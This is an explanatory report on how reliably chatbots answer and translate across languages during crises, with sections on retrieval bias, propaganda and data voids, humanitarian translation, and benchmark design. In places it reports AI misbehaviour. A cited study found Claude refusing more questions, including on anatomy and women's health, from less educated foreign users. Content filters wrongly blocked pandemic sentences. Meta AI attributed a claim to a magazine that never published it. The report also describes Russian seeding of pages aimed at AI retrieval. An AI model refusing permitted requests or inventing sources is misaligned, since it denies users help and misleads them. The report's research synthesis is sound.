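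Translating everything into English is less dependable. In the tests by Piratla and colleagues, it raised DeepSeek-R1's overall success from 23.7% to 36.2% but slightly lowered that of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. English may be the wrong language for recalling a local fact.

Combining thirteen attempts raises accuracy further, but it multiplies the computing required and could mean a longer wait, because the system has to produce thirteen answers and then choose between them. Putting several languages into one attempt doesn't avoid this, because the model almost never changed its answer after the first language.

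Choosing the right answer is also difficult. At least one of the thirteen attempts was correct on 81.7% of the questions, but the system picked a correct answer on only 59.3%. A majority vote works badly when only one or two languages produce the right answer, because the wrong answers outnumber it. Diskind and colleagues did slightly better on ECLeKTic with a procedure that can choose a minority answer, but it still missed more than a quarter of the questions that had a correct answer among the attempts.

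## Does web search remove the differences?

Web search doesn't remove the differences in accuracy between languages, and it can widen them. In the BBC news test, search raised accuracy much more in English than in Hindi, and most of the remaining errors came from retrieval.

Language can affect a web search at four steps. The model writes a query, an index (the search engine's stored copy of the web) returns matching pages, a ranking puts them in order, and the model turns the top few into one answer. At noon on Wednesday, Salma needs the notice that the council of Qasr Halim posted in Arabic at eleven, closing the south road. She will see that information only if the notice is not lost at any of the four steps.

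### Choosing a language for the query

A model that searches only in English may never find an Arabic notice, but staying in English was a rare mistake in the most demanding recent test, *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It gave ten search agents, which are models that can run many searches in a row, 200 puzzles with clues in at least two languages other than English and Chinese. One puzzle leads to the town of Čelinac through a church whose name is recorded only in French and a person whose name is recorded only in Serbian. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most puzzles (69.7%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the fewest (33.8%).

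Only 5.8% of the classifiable errors came from agents that kept searching in the language of the question or in English. In 22.2%, the agent switched to a language that didn't help, and in 37.8% it searched in some of the necessary languages but not all. Most of the other errors happened after the agent had searched in all the necessary languages.

The agents could work on each puzzle for up to six hours. A chatbot that runs two or three quick searches for Salma has less chance to try a second language, so it may stay in English more often than the agents did.

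English pages are a poor substitute when a question is local. *MSQA* (2026), a test with questions written from sources in each language, found English pages that directly answer only 43 of its 913 non-English questions. A longer search might have found more.

### What the index returns

Searches in some languages turn up fewer pages. *Sources of Truth* (2026) audited AI answers to questions about mental health, including three questions asked in seven languages. The answers cited an average of 12.3 sources in English, 11.2 in Spanish and 7.1 in Twi, a language of Ghana. National web domains, such as Japan's .jp, received 38% of citations for Japanese and Spanish but 3.3% for Twi and Nepali. Domains are a rough guide, however, since counting Twi pages on foreign and international sites raised the share of suitable sources for Twi from 2.5% to 37.6%.

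A search can also miss an indexed page because the page is in a different language from the query. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, kept 830 difficult questions in English and translated the documents that answered them into other languages, including French and Wolof. With the best search tool, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.3%. With an older tool that matches words rather than meaning, it fell from 45.1% to 17.5%. The model ran more searches after the translation but did not make up the loss.

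The researchers then gave three other models all the relevant documents, so they didn't need to search. Accuracy was 90–95% with the English originals and 78–89% when each question's documents were in a single assigned language. Finding the documents was the bigger problem, but the models also answered less accurately when the evidence and the question were in different languages.

Publishers' decisions also affect the index. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that credible outlets in democracies usually use paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are freely available. Paywalls may matter less than this suggests, because *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), a Canadian study, found that models readily used and cited paywalled articles.

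### Which pages come first

A search may return fifty pages, of which the model reads only the first five. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *All Languages Matter*, using Wikipedia articles in 13 languages. Well over half of the top five passages were in English or the language of the question. The researchers then sorted the same fifty candidates by language, had the model answer from each group separately, and kept the best answer. Because the fifty already included useful passages, the average score of a small Llama model rose from 48.9 to 63.6 out of 100, and its score in Arabic rose from 32.7 to 53.6.

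Better ranking alone would probably improve scores less than Wang and colleagues found. They chose the best of several answers by comparing them with the correct one, so part of the improvement comes from having more attempts. Even for English questions, the score rose by nine points.

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) argues that the apparent preference for English is largely a myth. For most questions in the same public collection, only the English Wikipedia contains the answer, so a system is right to pick English pages. But the questions were asked in English and then translated. One asks who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, a film that English pages cover well. The argument is weaker for questions like those in *MSQA*, and weaker still for town council notices.

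### When the documents disagree

If a model receives an English post from dawn that says the south road is open and the council's Arabic notice that says it is closed, it has to reconcile them.

Even when documents agree, models tend to cite the English one. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six open models several documents and translated only the one that supported a given sentence. The models cited that document less often than when it was in English, by about 8 percentage points in Spanish, 18 in Bengali and 24 in Swahili. They sometimes cited an irrelevant English page instead of a relevant one in another language. When the question was not in English, they often favoured documents in the question's language.

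*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, April 2026) tested LLMs on documents that contradict each other. Östling and Kurfalı inserted invented facts into real news articles. One article named John Delcroft as the original singer of a band called Cinderfax, and another named John Ashwren. The two articles were in different languages, chosen from Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish, and were placed among up to 25,000 words of other news.

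The researchers asked 12 models who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two articles and asked again. If a model answered "Ashwren" when the Chinese article gave that name and "Delcroft" when the Chinese article gave that one, it had followed the language. The researchers tested each model on 240 such pairs of document collections, with questions in all five languages, making 1,200 comparisons per model.

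The table uses the longest collections and covers the comparisons in which a model followed the language. It gives the share of those comparisons that each language won against the other four, calculated from the published counts. A share of 50% would mean no preference.

| Language of the information | All 12 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 66% | 34% |
| Turkish | 59% | 33% |
| English | 59% | 90% |
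| German | 58% | 63% |
| Russian | 17% | 24% |

The models generally passed over information in Russian, whether they came from China or the West. Other preferences varied, and GPT-5.2 strongly favoured English.

The language of the question also mattered. GPT-5.2 chose the Russian information in 67% of these cases when asked in Russian and in 20% when asked in English. Two people asking about the same documents in different languages could therefore get different names.

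Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but they miscounted. They measure the results for a single pair of languages against 1,200 comparisons, which is the total for all ten pairs, when each pair has only 120. With the correct total, GPT-5.2 followed the language in 54% of comparisons, and the 12 models together did so in 32%. Some of those cases will be due to chance, because swapping the languages can also change an answer at random.

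The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. With short collections, GPT-5.2 gave a single name all 2,400 times, but the prompt required it to answer with only the full name. When the researchers removed that instruction, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of answers and the smaller GPT-5 nano did so in 12%. A chatbot without such an instruction would therefore reveal more conflicts than the main result suggests, but still fewer than half.

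Nobody knows why the models avoid Russian. They could find facts in collections written entirely in Russian, so poor comprehension can't be the whole explanation. The alphabet is an unlikely cause because the models did well with Chinese. The amount of training text is also an unlikely cause because they often did better with Turkish than with English.

The experiment used mostly small models, with any reasoning set to a minimum. The articles were machine-translated from English and used English-sounding names, and nothing made one more credible than the other. With real reports, a model could compare dates and sources, and it should favor a notice from eleven o'clock over a post from dawn in any language. Arabic was not among the five languages tested, so it is unknown how a model would treat Salma's two documents.

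### Data voids and Russian propaganda

A data void is a topic on which a search finds few or no credible sources. If the only page about an alleged event is propaganda, a chatbot that searches for the event will find nothing else. Researchers disagree about to what extent Russia plants such pages for AI models to find, and whether this works.

In *Talking points*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or sites linked to Russian intelligence. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

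The prompt language made little difference. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 in French and German. ChatGPT cited the same English RT article, reposted on an Azerbaijani site, when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German. All five languages tested are high-resource, so the result is weak evidence about Arabic and even weaker evidence about Tigrinya.

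The study counted citations, not false statements. An answer about peace talks might properly cite Moscow for Moscow's own position.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether four chatbots repeated false claims. They asked each chatbot 13 questions in English, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda page to support the claim. Most of the other 30 that cited Pravda warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

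All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The 96 answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, contained none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful seeding would have affected answers to both kinds of question, and that a lack of credible sources is therefore the better explanation.

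The two studies are compatible. The 18% figure covers every kind of Russian state source, and only two of the links that Maristany de las Casas found led to the Pravda network. He also suggests that data voids may explain why some topics attracted more Russian sources, and says the data are too limited to tell whether seeding works on a large scale.

Seeded articles can also fill voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda aims at voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other media cover the subject. But the network publishes up to 23,000 articles a day, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue figure that Pulse-Z reports, so it will fill many voids without aiming at them. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked Russian documents that set out a goal of shaping what AI systems will later "know", which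 is evidence of intent but not of success.

Several tests could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could find a claim that only propaganda sites cover, wait for a credible outlet to report on it, and ask again. If a lack of credible coverage was the cause, the chatbot should then cite propaganda less often. They could also study subjects with plenty of credible coverage, where propaganda pages would have to displace better ones to be cited. Repeating the questions with search switched off would show what the model had learned in training. The most direct evidence would be the companies' search logs, which record the pages a chatbot found but did not cite.

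### A sanctioned outlet in July 2026

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a later report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, makes a stronger case for deliberate manipulation. It examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human-rights group that was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, and is under EU and US sanctions. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the group's articles and tested five models on them in English, German and French.

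Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. GPT-4.1 mini cited one of the group's articles as evidence that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model, which was available only to developers.

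Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, adds that the 3,000 answers contained 437 different links to the group's material. He also reports that 98% of the pages examined were set to let AI crawlers copy unlimited text, which he takes as a sign that the group designed its pages for machines. But flyingpenguin's hostile blog post, *Haversack of RAG*, points out that a common WordPress plugin applies this setting by default, and that Demos's own page has it too.

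Another objection in the post is that the models might have remembered the stories from training. Memory alone is unlikely to explain the answers that cited links. A void still could, because few credible outlets would write about claims this bizarre. The Demos result therefore shows that a sanctioned group's pages can reach users, but not that the group had to target AI models for this to happen.

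### Where voids are likeliest

None of these studies followed an event hour by hour or tested propaganda in a low-resource language. Voids are plausibly most common early in a crisis and in languages with few news outlets, but this is an inference.

In Qasr Halim, the army could announce within minutes that it had killed five fighters, while the hospital needed until noon the next day to count 14 dead. In between, a search for the death toll would have found only the army's figure, and the chatbot could have repeated it without being biased. Once news agencies had reported the hospital's count, a search would have found that too, at least in English.

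In a language with two news sites and no fact-checkers, a gap in reliable coverage might last for months. Propagandists may ignore such a language as well. A search would then find nothing, and the user would be more likely to get an evasive answer than a false one.

### Better searches, labels and agreements

Searching in the local language first should help with questions that only a local office can answer, such as whether a road is open. The puzzles in *CocoonBench* suggest that this is a good start but not enough. When Zeng and colleagues asked the question in a language tied to one of the clues, the share of errors caused by searching in only some of the needed languages fell from 51% to 13.5%, but the share caused by searching in the wrong language rose from about 15% to 34%.

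Local-language search could also do harm if one government controls the local press. A search for who fired the missile might then return mainly the army's account. It is safer to search in both the local language and a widely used one, and to make sure the model reads pages from each.

*The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) tested a simple version of this with Arabic and English, always taking ten passages from each language. Retrieval accuracy improved by about 3–5% with one search tool and 20% with another, with no significant loss when the question and the document were in the same language. A fixed quota may work less well if one language has nothing relevant, because half of the passages would be useless. Wang and colleagues instead retrained the ranking model to favour passages that had led to correct answers, whatever their language, which improved results in several languages.

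Showing the language and date of each source would help people notice what a search has missed. If Salma read "Open, according to an English post from dawn", she would know to look for something newer in Arabic. Chatbots can already name their sources but often don't. In the Canadian audit, they named a Canadian source in the text of 28% of answers, and named the outlet in 74–97% when asked to. But a label doesn't help much if the model has left out the conflicting page. It can also mislead when a site has copied its text from somewhere else, as the Azerbaijani site did with RT's article.

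Agreements with local media could add missing pages to the search index. At present, a few large publishers dominate AI tools' news citations. The British think tank IPPR found that, on average, 34% of each tool's news citations go to a single brand (reported in Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*).

A chatbot can answer accurately without one large outlet if others report the same facts, as Suzgun and colleagues found with the BBC. A small town's newspaper has no such substitutes. It also has the most to lose, because a chatbot that summarises its reports may take away the readers who pay for them. A fair agreement would have to compensate the newspaper for that loss, or the gap in local news could grow.

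The most useful agreement for Salma would let chatbots read the council's notices within minutes of publication. More international news would not help her much.

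## What are the consequences for people and relief organisations in a crisis?

The clearest consequence for relief organisations is that, in many of the languages they need most, machine translation can turn a request for help into usable English but can't translate a warning well enough to use in reply. The evidence is less complete for people who ask a chatbot themselves. The answers are worse in some languages, and many users trust them, but the evidence that people act on wrong answers and come to harm is mostly indirect. A chatbot may also be better than the sources they would otherwise have used.

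### Translation works better in one direction

Relief workers who don't speak the local language have to read messages from affected people and send instructions back. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested AI translation in both directions with TICO-19, a collection of texts about Covid-19 that human translators put into dozens of languages. They tested four models on about 2,000 sentences in each of 30 languages. Organisations can download and run these models themselves, which suits aid agencies with small budgets and disaster zones, where internet connections often fail.

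The scores below measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the wording of a machine translation matches that of a human one. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a translation scoring below 20 loses much of the information, while one scoring above 35 is generally understandable. They recommend a score above 50 for messages to the public.

| Average score | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
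| NLLB-200 | 32 | 41 |
| Aya-101 | 22 | 33 |
| X-ALMA | 17 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 14 |

Of the four models, all except X-ALMA were weaker at translating out of English than into it. Even NLLB-200, which Meta built for low-resource languages, averaged less than 35 when translating out of English, the direction usually needed for instructions.

The averages are more trustworthy than the scores for single languages, some of which are hard to believe. NLLB-200 scored 45 into Nigerian Fulfulde, which has very little digital text, but less than 6 into Latin American Spanish. The averages would still be right if some scores were listed under the wrong language. Scores for different target languages are also only roughly comparable, because a correct translation has more chances to differ from the human one in a language with many word endings.

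Stronger systems show the same imbalance. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on the same collection in May and June 2026. The systems included Google Translate, Microsoft's translator, GPT-5.4 and small versions of Gemini and Claude. They called a system usable for a language if it passed minimum scores on two measures.

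Each of nine major languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, had at least one usable system for translating into and out of English. Results were much worse for the languages that Translators without Borders, a humanitarian group, had named as priorities during the pandemic. About half of them had a usable system into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one out of English. Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, had no system that was even borderline usable in either direction. Google Translate usually did best in the priority languages, and the chatbot models rarely did.

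The gap is widest where epidemics are most common. Bansal and colleagues cite research that classed 32% of Africa's natural disasters between 1995 and 2022 as biological, mainly epidemics, compared with less than 6% on every other continent. Of the African languages they tested, only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic were usable in both directions.

A system that works today may also get worse. On one of the two measures, Google's translations from Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then recovered to 59 in 2026. An agency that tested them in 2023 and didn't check again would have missed the drop. The content filters on OpenAI's models wrongly blocked some of the pandemic sentences. The study's main weakness is that people checked only a few of the translations, all into English, so the line between usable and unusable is approximate.

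### How urgent is a gas leak?

Relief organisations may also want a model to sort messages so that staff see the most urgent first. To test this, Ticona and Anastasopoulos had GPT-4o mini write short messages about disasters, selected 100, and had a small version of NLLB-200 translate them into 29 more languages. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 then gave each message one of six labels, from "Not Urgent" to "Critical".

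| Message | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Rivers rising, shelters needed | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not Urgent |
| Strong winds, help wanted with trimming trees | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent | No label |

These examples aren't typical, because the researchers chose them for how much their labels varied. But in 16 of the 30 languages, more than a fifth of the messages got no valid label from Llama.

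The model also made mistakes in English, where it rated trimming trees as more urgent than opening shelters during a flood, so an organisation couldn't have relied on it in any language.

For comparison, eight graduate students labelled the messages, two each for Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each student read half of the messages in English and half in their own language. Their judgements were broadly consistent across languages, which suggests the messages remained clear in those four translations, though nobody checked this for Amharic or Marathi.

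Some of the model's inconsistency may come from the translations. The Marathi version of the message about strong winds leaves out the request for help, and the Chinese version of the message about a gas leak can be read as describing a leak of "atmosphere". An agency that sorts translated messages would get the wrong priorities whether the fault lay with the translator or with the model that assigns the labels, but it would need to know which one to replace.

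Llama 3.2 1B is tiny by current standards, and Meta officially supports it in only eight languages. Larger models would probably do much better, though the study didn't test any.

### Writing the warning in each language

An organisation could have a model write warnings directly in each language instead of translating them. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) tested this in English, Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. Native speakers translated 1,000 English warnings about events such as floods, fires and attacks, and the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on all five languages together. They trained one version with prompts that only described the events, and another with prompts that also included official American safety guidance for that type of disaster.

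One native speaker per language read three candidate warnings for each of 50 events and picked the best. When the prompt included the guidance, the Bulgarian reader rejected all three candidates for 13 of the 50 events because of errors. Without the guidance, the same reader chose one for every event, although some still had flaws.

The automatic scores did not reveal the problem. Bulgarian warnings written with and without the guidance overlapped almost equally with the human versions (0.283 and 0.281 on a scale from 0 to 1). An agency that looked only at these scores could have sent out warnings that a Bulgarian reader found unacceptable.

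Four of the five readers preferred the version without guidance, perhaps because a long prompt makes the model focus less on the event. The Greek reader found the warnings written with guidance clearer and better at conveying urgency. Each language had only one reader, so some of these differences may reflect personal taste.

Models are likely to make worse errors in Dinka or Tigrinya than in Bulgarian, which is an official language of the European Union and has far more digital text. Someone who reads the language should check each warning before it goes out, but such people are hardest to find for the languages the models handle worst.

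### Forecasting violence where few reporters work

Aid agencies also use forecasts to decide where to send food and staff before violence gets worse. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether language models are worse at forecasting conflicts that get little news coverage. It compared the number of English-language articles with the number of violent events and protests in 22 countries. Israel had about 64 articles per event, Ukraine about 4 and Myanmar 0.29.

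Nemkova asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to predict whether conflict deaths in a country would rise at least 30% above their recent level within 30 days. The two models answered 1,628 such questions covering 2020 to early 2026. Nemkova also trained a simple statistical model on the earlier cases and compared all the forecasts on the latest 660.

The table uses the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted escalations that happened with the share of actual escalations that the model predicted. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that never predicts an escalation correctly scores 0.

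| News coverage | Always answering "yes" | Llama | Llama with evidence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with evidence | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin (7 countries) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Medium (11) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Heavy (4) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

When given no evidence, both language models scored lowest in the heavily covered countries, so scores don't fall steadily as coverage gets thinner. The scores there were low partly because escalations were rare (5 of 120 cases). GPT-4o predicted none of the five, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

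In the countries with thin coverage, such as Myanmar, South Sudan and Yemen, Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. Its score of 0.40 is what anyone would get by always answering "yes". A forecast that predicts escalation every month can't help an agency decide where to send supplies.

Nemkova then gave the models the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months as evidence. Scores rose in the heavily covered countries and fell everywhere else. In thinly covered countries, GPT-4o predicted 32 of the 53 escalations without the evidence but only 8 with it. Individual countries could differ from this pattern. In Myanmar, GPT-4o still predicted all three escalations, and its false alarms fell from 27 to 2.

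Nemkova concludes that the language models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. But the test makes that outcome likely. Without the evidence, a model had only the country and the dates, which gave it almost nothing to distinguish one month from the next. The comparison with the statistical model is also unequal, because only that model received detailed figures on recent deaths. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones with better data might do well. Still, an agency that asks a chatbot whether violence in South Sudan is about to escalate should not take a plain "yes" as a warning.

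### From a wrong answer to harm

A mistranslated warning can reach thousands of people who never chose to use AI. When someone asks a chatbot directly, several things have to happen before a worse answer in their language hurts them:

1. They ask a chatbot during a crisis.
2. The answer is worse because of their language.
3. They believe it.
4. They act on it.
5. The action, or the failure to act, harms them.

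Good evidence shows that people increasingly ask chatbots about the news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people surveyed did so weekly in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. About a third of weekly users wanted the latest news, and a third said they used chatbots partly to translate news into their preferred language. Only 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news.

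According to the University of Oxford, the figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, so they leave out people without internet access. They also cover news in general rather than crises specifically. In a disaster, more people might turn to chatbots because they need answers quickly, or fewer might because the network is down. The claim that many people ask chatbots during a crisis is therefore an inference.

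The second link has the most evidence, though the size of the gap depends on the model, the language and the question. GPT-3.5 gave different death tolls for the same airstrike. Information about the user can also affect a model's answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, country of origin and command of English.

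GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate on questions about misconceptions when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It declined to discuss subjects such as anatomy and women's health with some less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions for other users.

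All the questions were in English, so this effect is separate from the language gap and could add to it. A displaced woman who explains her situation to get relevant advice might receive a worse answer because of what she disclosed. But the invented descriptions were often caricatures, few people introduce themselves this way, and the models are from early 2024. The study therefore doesn't show that current chatbots have this problem, but it is a reason to test them for it.

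People who use chatbots for news often believe them. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, which suggests that roughly half of the users regularly check, though they may have overstated how often. Rathi and colleagues found that readers also tend to rely on confident wording. None of this research took place in a crisis, when people may check more because the stakes are higher or less because they have no time.

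The evidence on whether people act is thinner. In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, Bittle (2026) reports that in October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the American Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect chatbot-made graphic of where dangerous winds might strike. Most emergency agencies forbid their staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that many probably do so anyway. The case happened in English, so it does not involve a language gap, but it shows that a chatbot's error can reach the public with an official's authority behind it.

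The closest example of actual harm comes from machine translation. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, errors in translations from Pashto and Dari led to the rejection of at least one Afghan refugee's claim. The group provides human translators, so it has an interest in how machine translation compares with them, and asylum claims move more slowly than evacuations. Still, the case shows how a translation error can hurt someone who has no chance to notice it.

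A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the injury count depends on the steps with the least evidence. Suppose 100,000 people live in a flooded region and 10% of them ask a chatbot which road is safe. In their language, 20% of the answers are wrong. Half of the people who get a wrong answer believe it, half of those act on it, and one in fifty of those is injured. That makes 10 injuries. If only 10% of the answers were wrong, as in English, there would be 5 injuries, so the language gap would account for the other 5.

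If people acted on wrong answers a third as often, and doing so were a third as dangerous, the total would fall from 10 injuries to about 1. Measuring accuracy more precisely wouldn't show which total is closer to the truth. These factors also affect each other. Someone who receives a garbled answer may notice and ignore it, while someone with no other source may follow even a doubtful one.

### Chatbots built for refugees

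Humanitarian organisations have built their own chatbots, which can limit answers to material that staff have checked. The Refugee Solidarity Network (2024) made a prototype for asylum seekers in Turkey and collected more than 120 questions and answers about their rights and the procedures they face, in languages including Arabic, Pashto and Somali. A summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, lists factual errors, bias and privacy among the project's main concerns.

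The International Rescue Committee offers refugees in the United States a WhatsApp chatbot called ALMA in Dari/Farsi, English, Spanish and Swahili. The organisation describes the guidance as reliable, but confirming this would require an independent test.

In 2025, twelve linguists graded how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered refugees' questions in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* examines whether automatic checks can catch bad answers to asylum questions in English and Farsi, using criteria such as accuracy, safety and practicality.

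Grading answers this way improves the evidence for the second link. To learn about the later links, an organisation would have to ask users a few days later what they did with the advice and what happened as a result. An organisation already in contact with its users can do this much more easily than OpenAI or Google.

### What would people use instead?

A wrong answer does harm only if the person would have done better without it. Salma can phone the council of Qasr Halim instead of asking a chatbot about the south road. If the phone lines are down, her only alternative may be a neighbour who has heard that the road is open, and a chatbot that is wrong one time in five could still be the better choice.

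A chatbot can be worse in Arabic than in English and still be better than anything else available in Arabic. The gap would then be unfair to Arabic speakers, who would benefit less than English speakers, but taking the chatbot away would leave them worse off.

The best recent support for this argument is a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots with web access and compared the answers with results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

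The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The scoring favoured the search engines, because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A page with one good link passed, even if a reader would have had to pick that link out from several bad ones.

The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered. People who think they are using an ordinary search engine may therefore be reading the least reliable of the three sources.

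Some of the chatbots' failed answers included a useful warning that a hurried reader could miss. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. The chatbot did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

The test was entirely in English, so it can't show whether chatbots also beat search engines in Arabic, Hausa or Mandarin. NewsGuard found more false claims in its Mandarin audit than in English, but it didn't include search engines, which may also do worse in Mandarin. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many answers counted as failures gave helpful context.

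The test also didn't follow events as they happened. Some of the stories were several months old, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of each. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported NewsGuard's warning that chatbots had become more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news. They had gained web search and stopped declining questions, so they answered even when reliable reports were scarce. The 2026 models may handle breaking news better, but a test of older stories can't confirm that.

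Chatbots also have an advantage over search engines because they can find information in one language and summarise it in another, which matters most to people with few sources in their own language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only existing correction was in Turkish. A chatbot found the correction and summarised it for him. During an epidemic, a chatbot could do the same for a Somali speaker with health advice that exists only in English or French, provided its Somali was good enough to convey the advice accurately.

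Relief organisations face a similar choice when they have no translator. Bansal and colleagues suggest that they may have to send messages in a more widely spoken language of the region, which excludes people who don't speak it. A rough machine translation might reach some of those people. The risk is probably worth taking for a notice about where to collect blankets, because a family that misunderstands it loses an hour. But an evacuation order that names the wrong road could be worse than no message.

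## How can reliability across languages be measured?

The best way to measure reliability across languages is to collect questions from local sources in each language, translate them into the other languages, and ask every question in every language. A trustworthy result also requires several hundred questions, graders who read the language well, and a rule for scoring answers about disputed facts. Few tests meet all these conditions, so a published gap of a few points may be caused by the test's design rather than by the chatbot.

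### Translated questions and local questions

If a model scores lower in Arabic on parallel questions, the cause can only be the language, the translation or chance. But most parallel tests are first written in English. An American exam translated into Arabic shows how well a model answers American questions in Arabic, which is of little use to someone in Qasr Halim. A clumsy translation can also widen the gap by making a question harder in Arabic than in English.

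Locally sourced questions are closer to what people in a region ask, but one language's set may be harder than another's. In *MSQA*, models scored well in Thai and Portuguese partly because those sets contain more easy questions. The Japanese set has more questions about history and beliefs, which made it harder.

*MSQA* also tested candidate questions on three models and reviewed those the models usually got right, sometimes revising or replacing them. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be on randomly chosen questions. *MSQA* required every answer to be a fact that never changes, which suits a test of cultural knowledge but excludes death tolls and road closures.

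A test of accuracy on local facts should name the town and the date in each question. Otherwise it will mix factual errors with wrong guesses about what the question means. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, uses 2,156 questions in 12 languages about facts that vary from place to place, such as laws and measurements, and leaves out the place to see which one a model assumes. In an example from EPFL's *Beyond translation*, a chatbot is asked in Greek about local traffic rules and answers in fluent Greek, but on the basis of UK law.

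### Asking both sets in both languages

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) combined the two designs in 31 languages. For each language, the researchers took passages from its 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages, and annotators removed topics that were well known worldwide. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language, each with one short answer. Two other people then answered each question, and the researchers dropped it if either person disputed the original answer or found the question ambiguous. Translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the rest into English.

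Each of the 30 languages can then be compared with English using four scores. Here is an invented example for Arabic.

| Accuracy (%) | Asked in Arabic | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about towns in Arabic-speaking countries | 60 | 66 |
| Questions about towns in English-speaking countries | 72 | 84 |

Someone who tested each set only in its own language would find 60% and 84%. That difference of 24 points mixes the language gap with the regional gap. The other two scores separate them:

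language gap = ((66 − 60) + (84 − 72)) ÷ 2 = 9 points

regional gap = ((72 − 60) + (84 − 66)) ÷ 2 = 15 points

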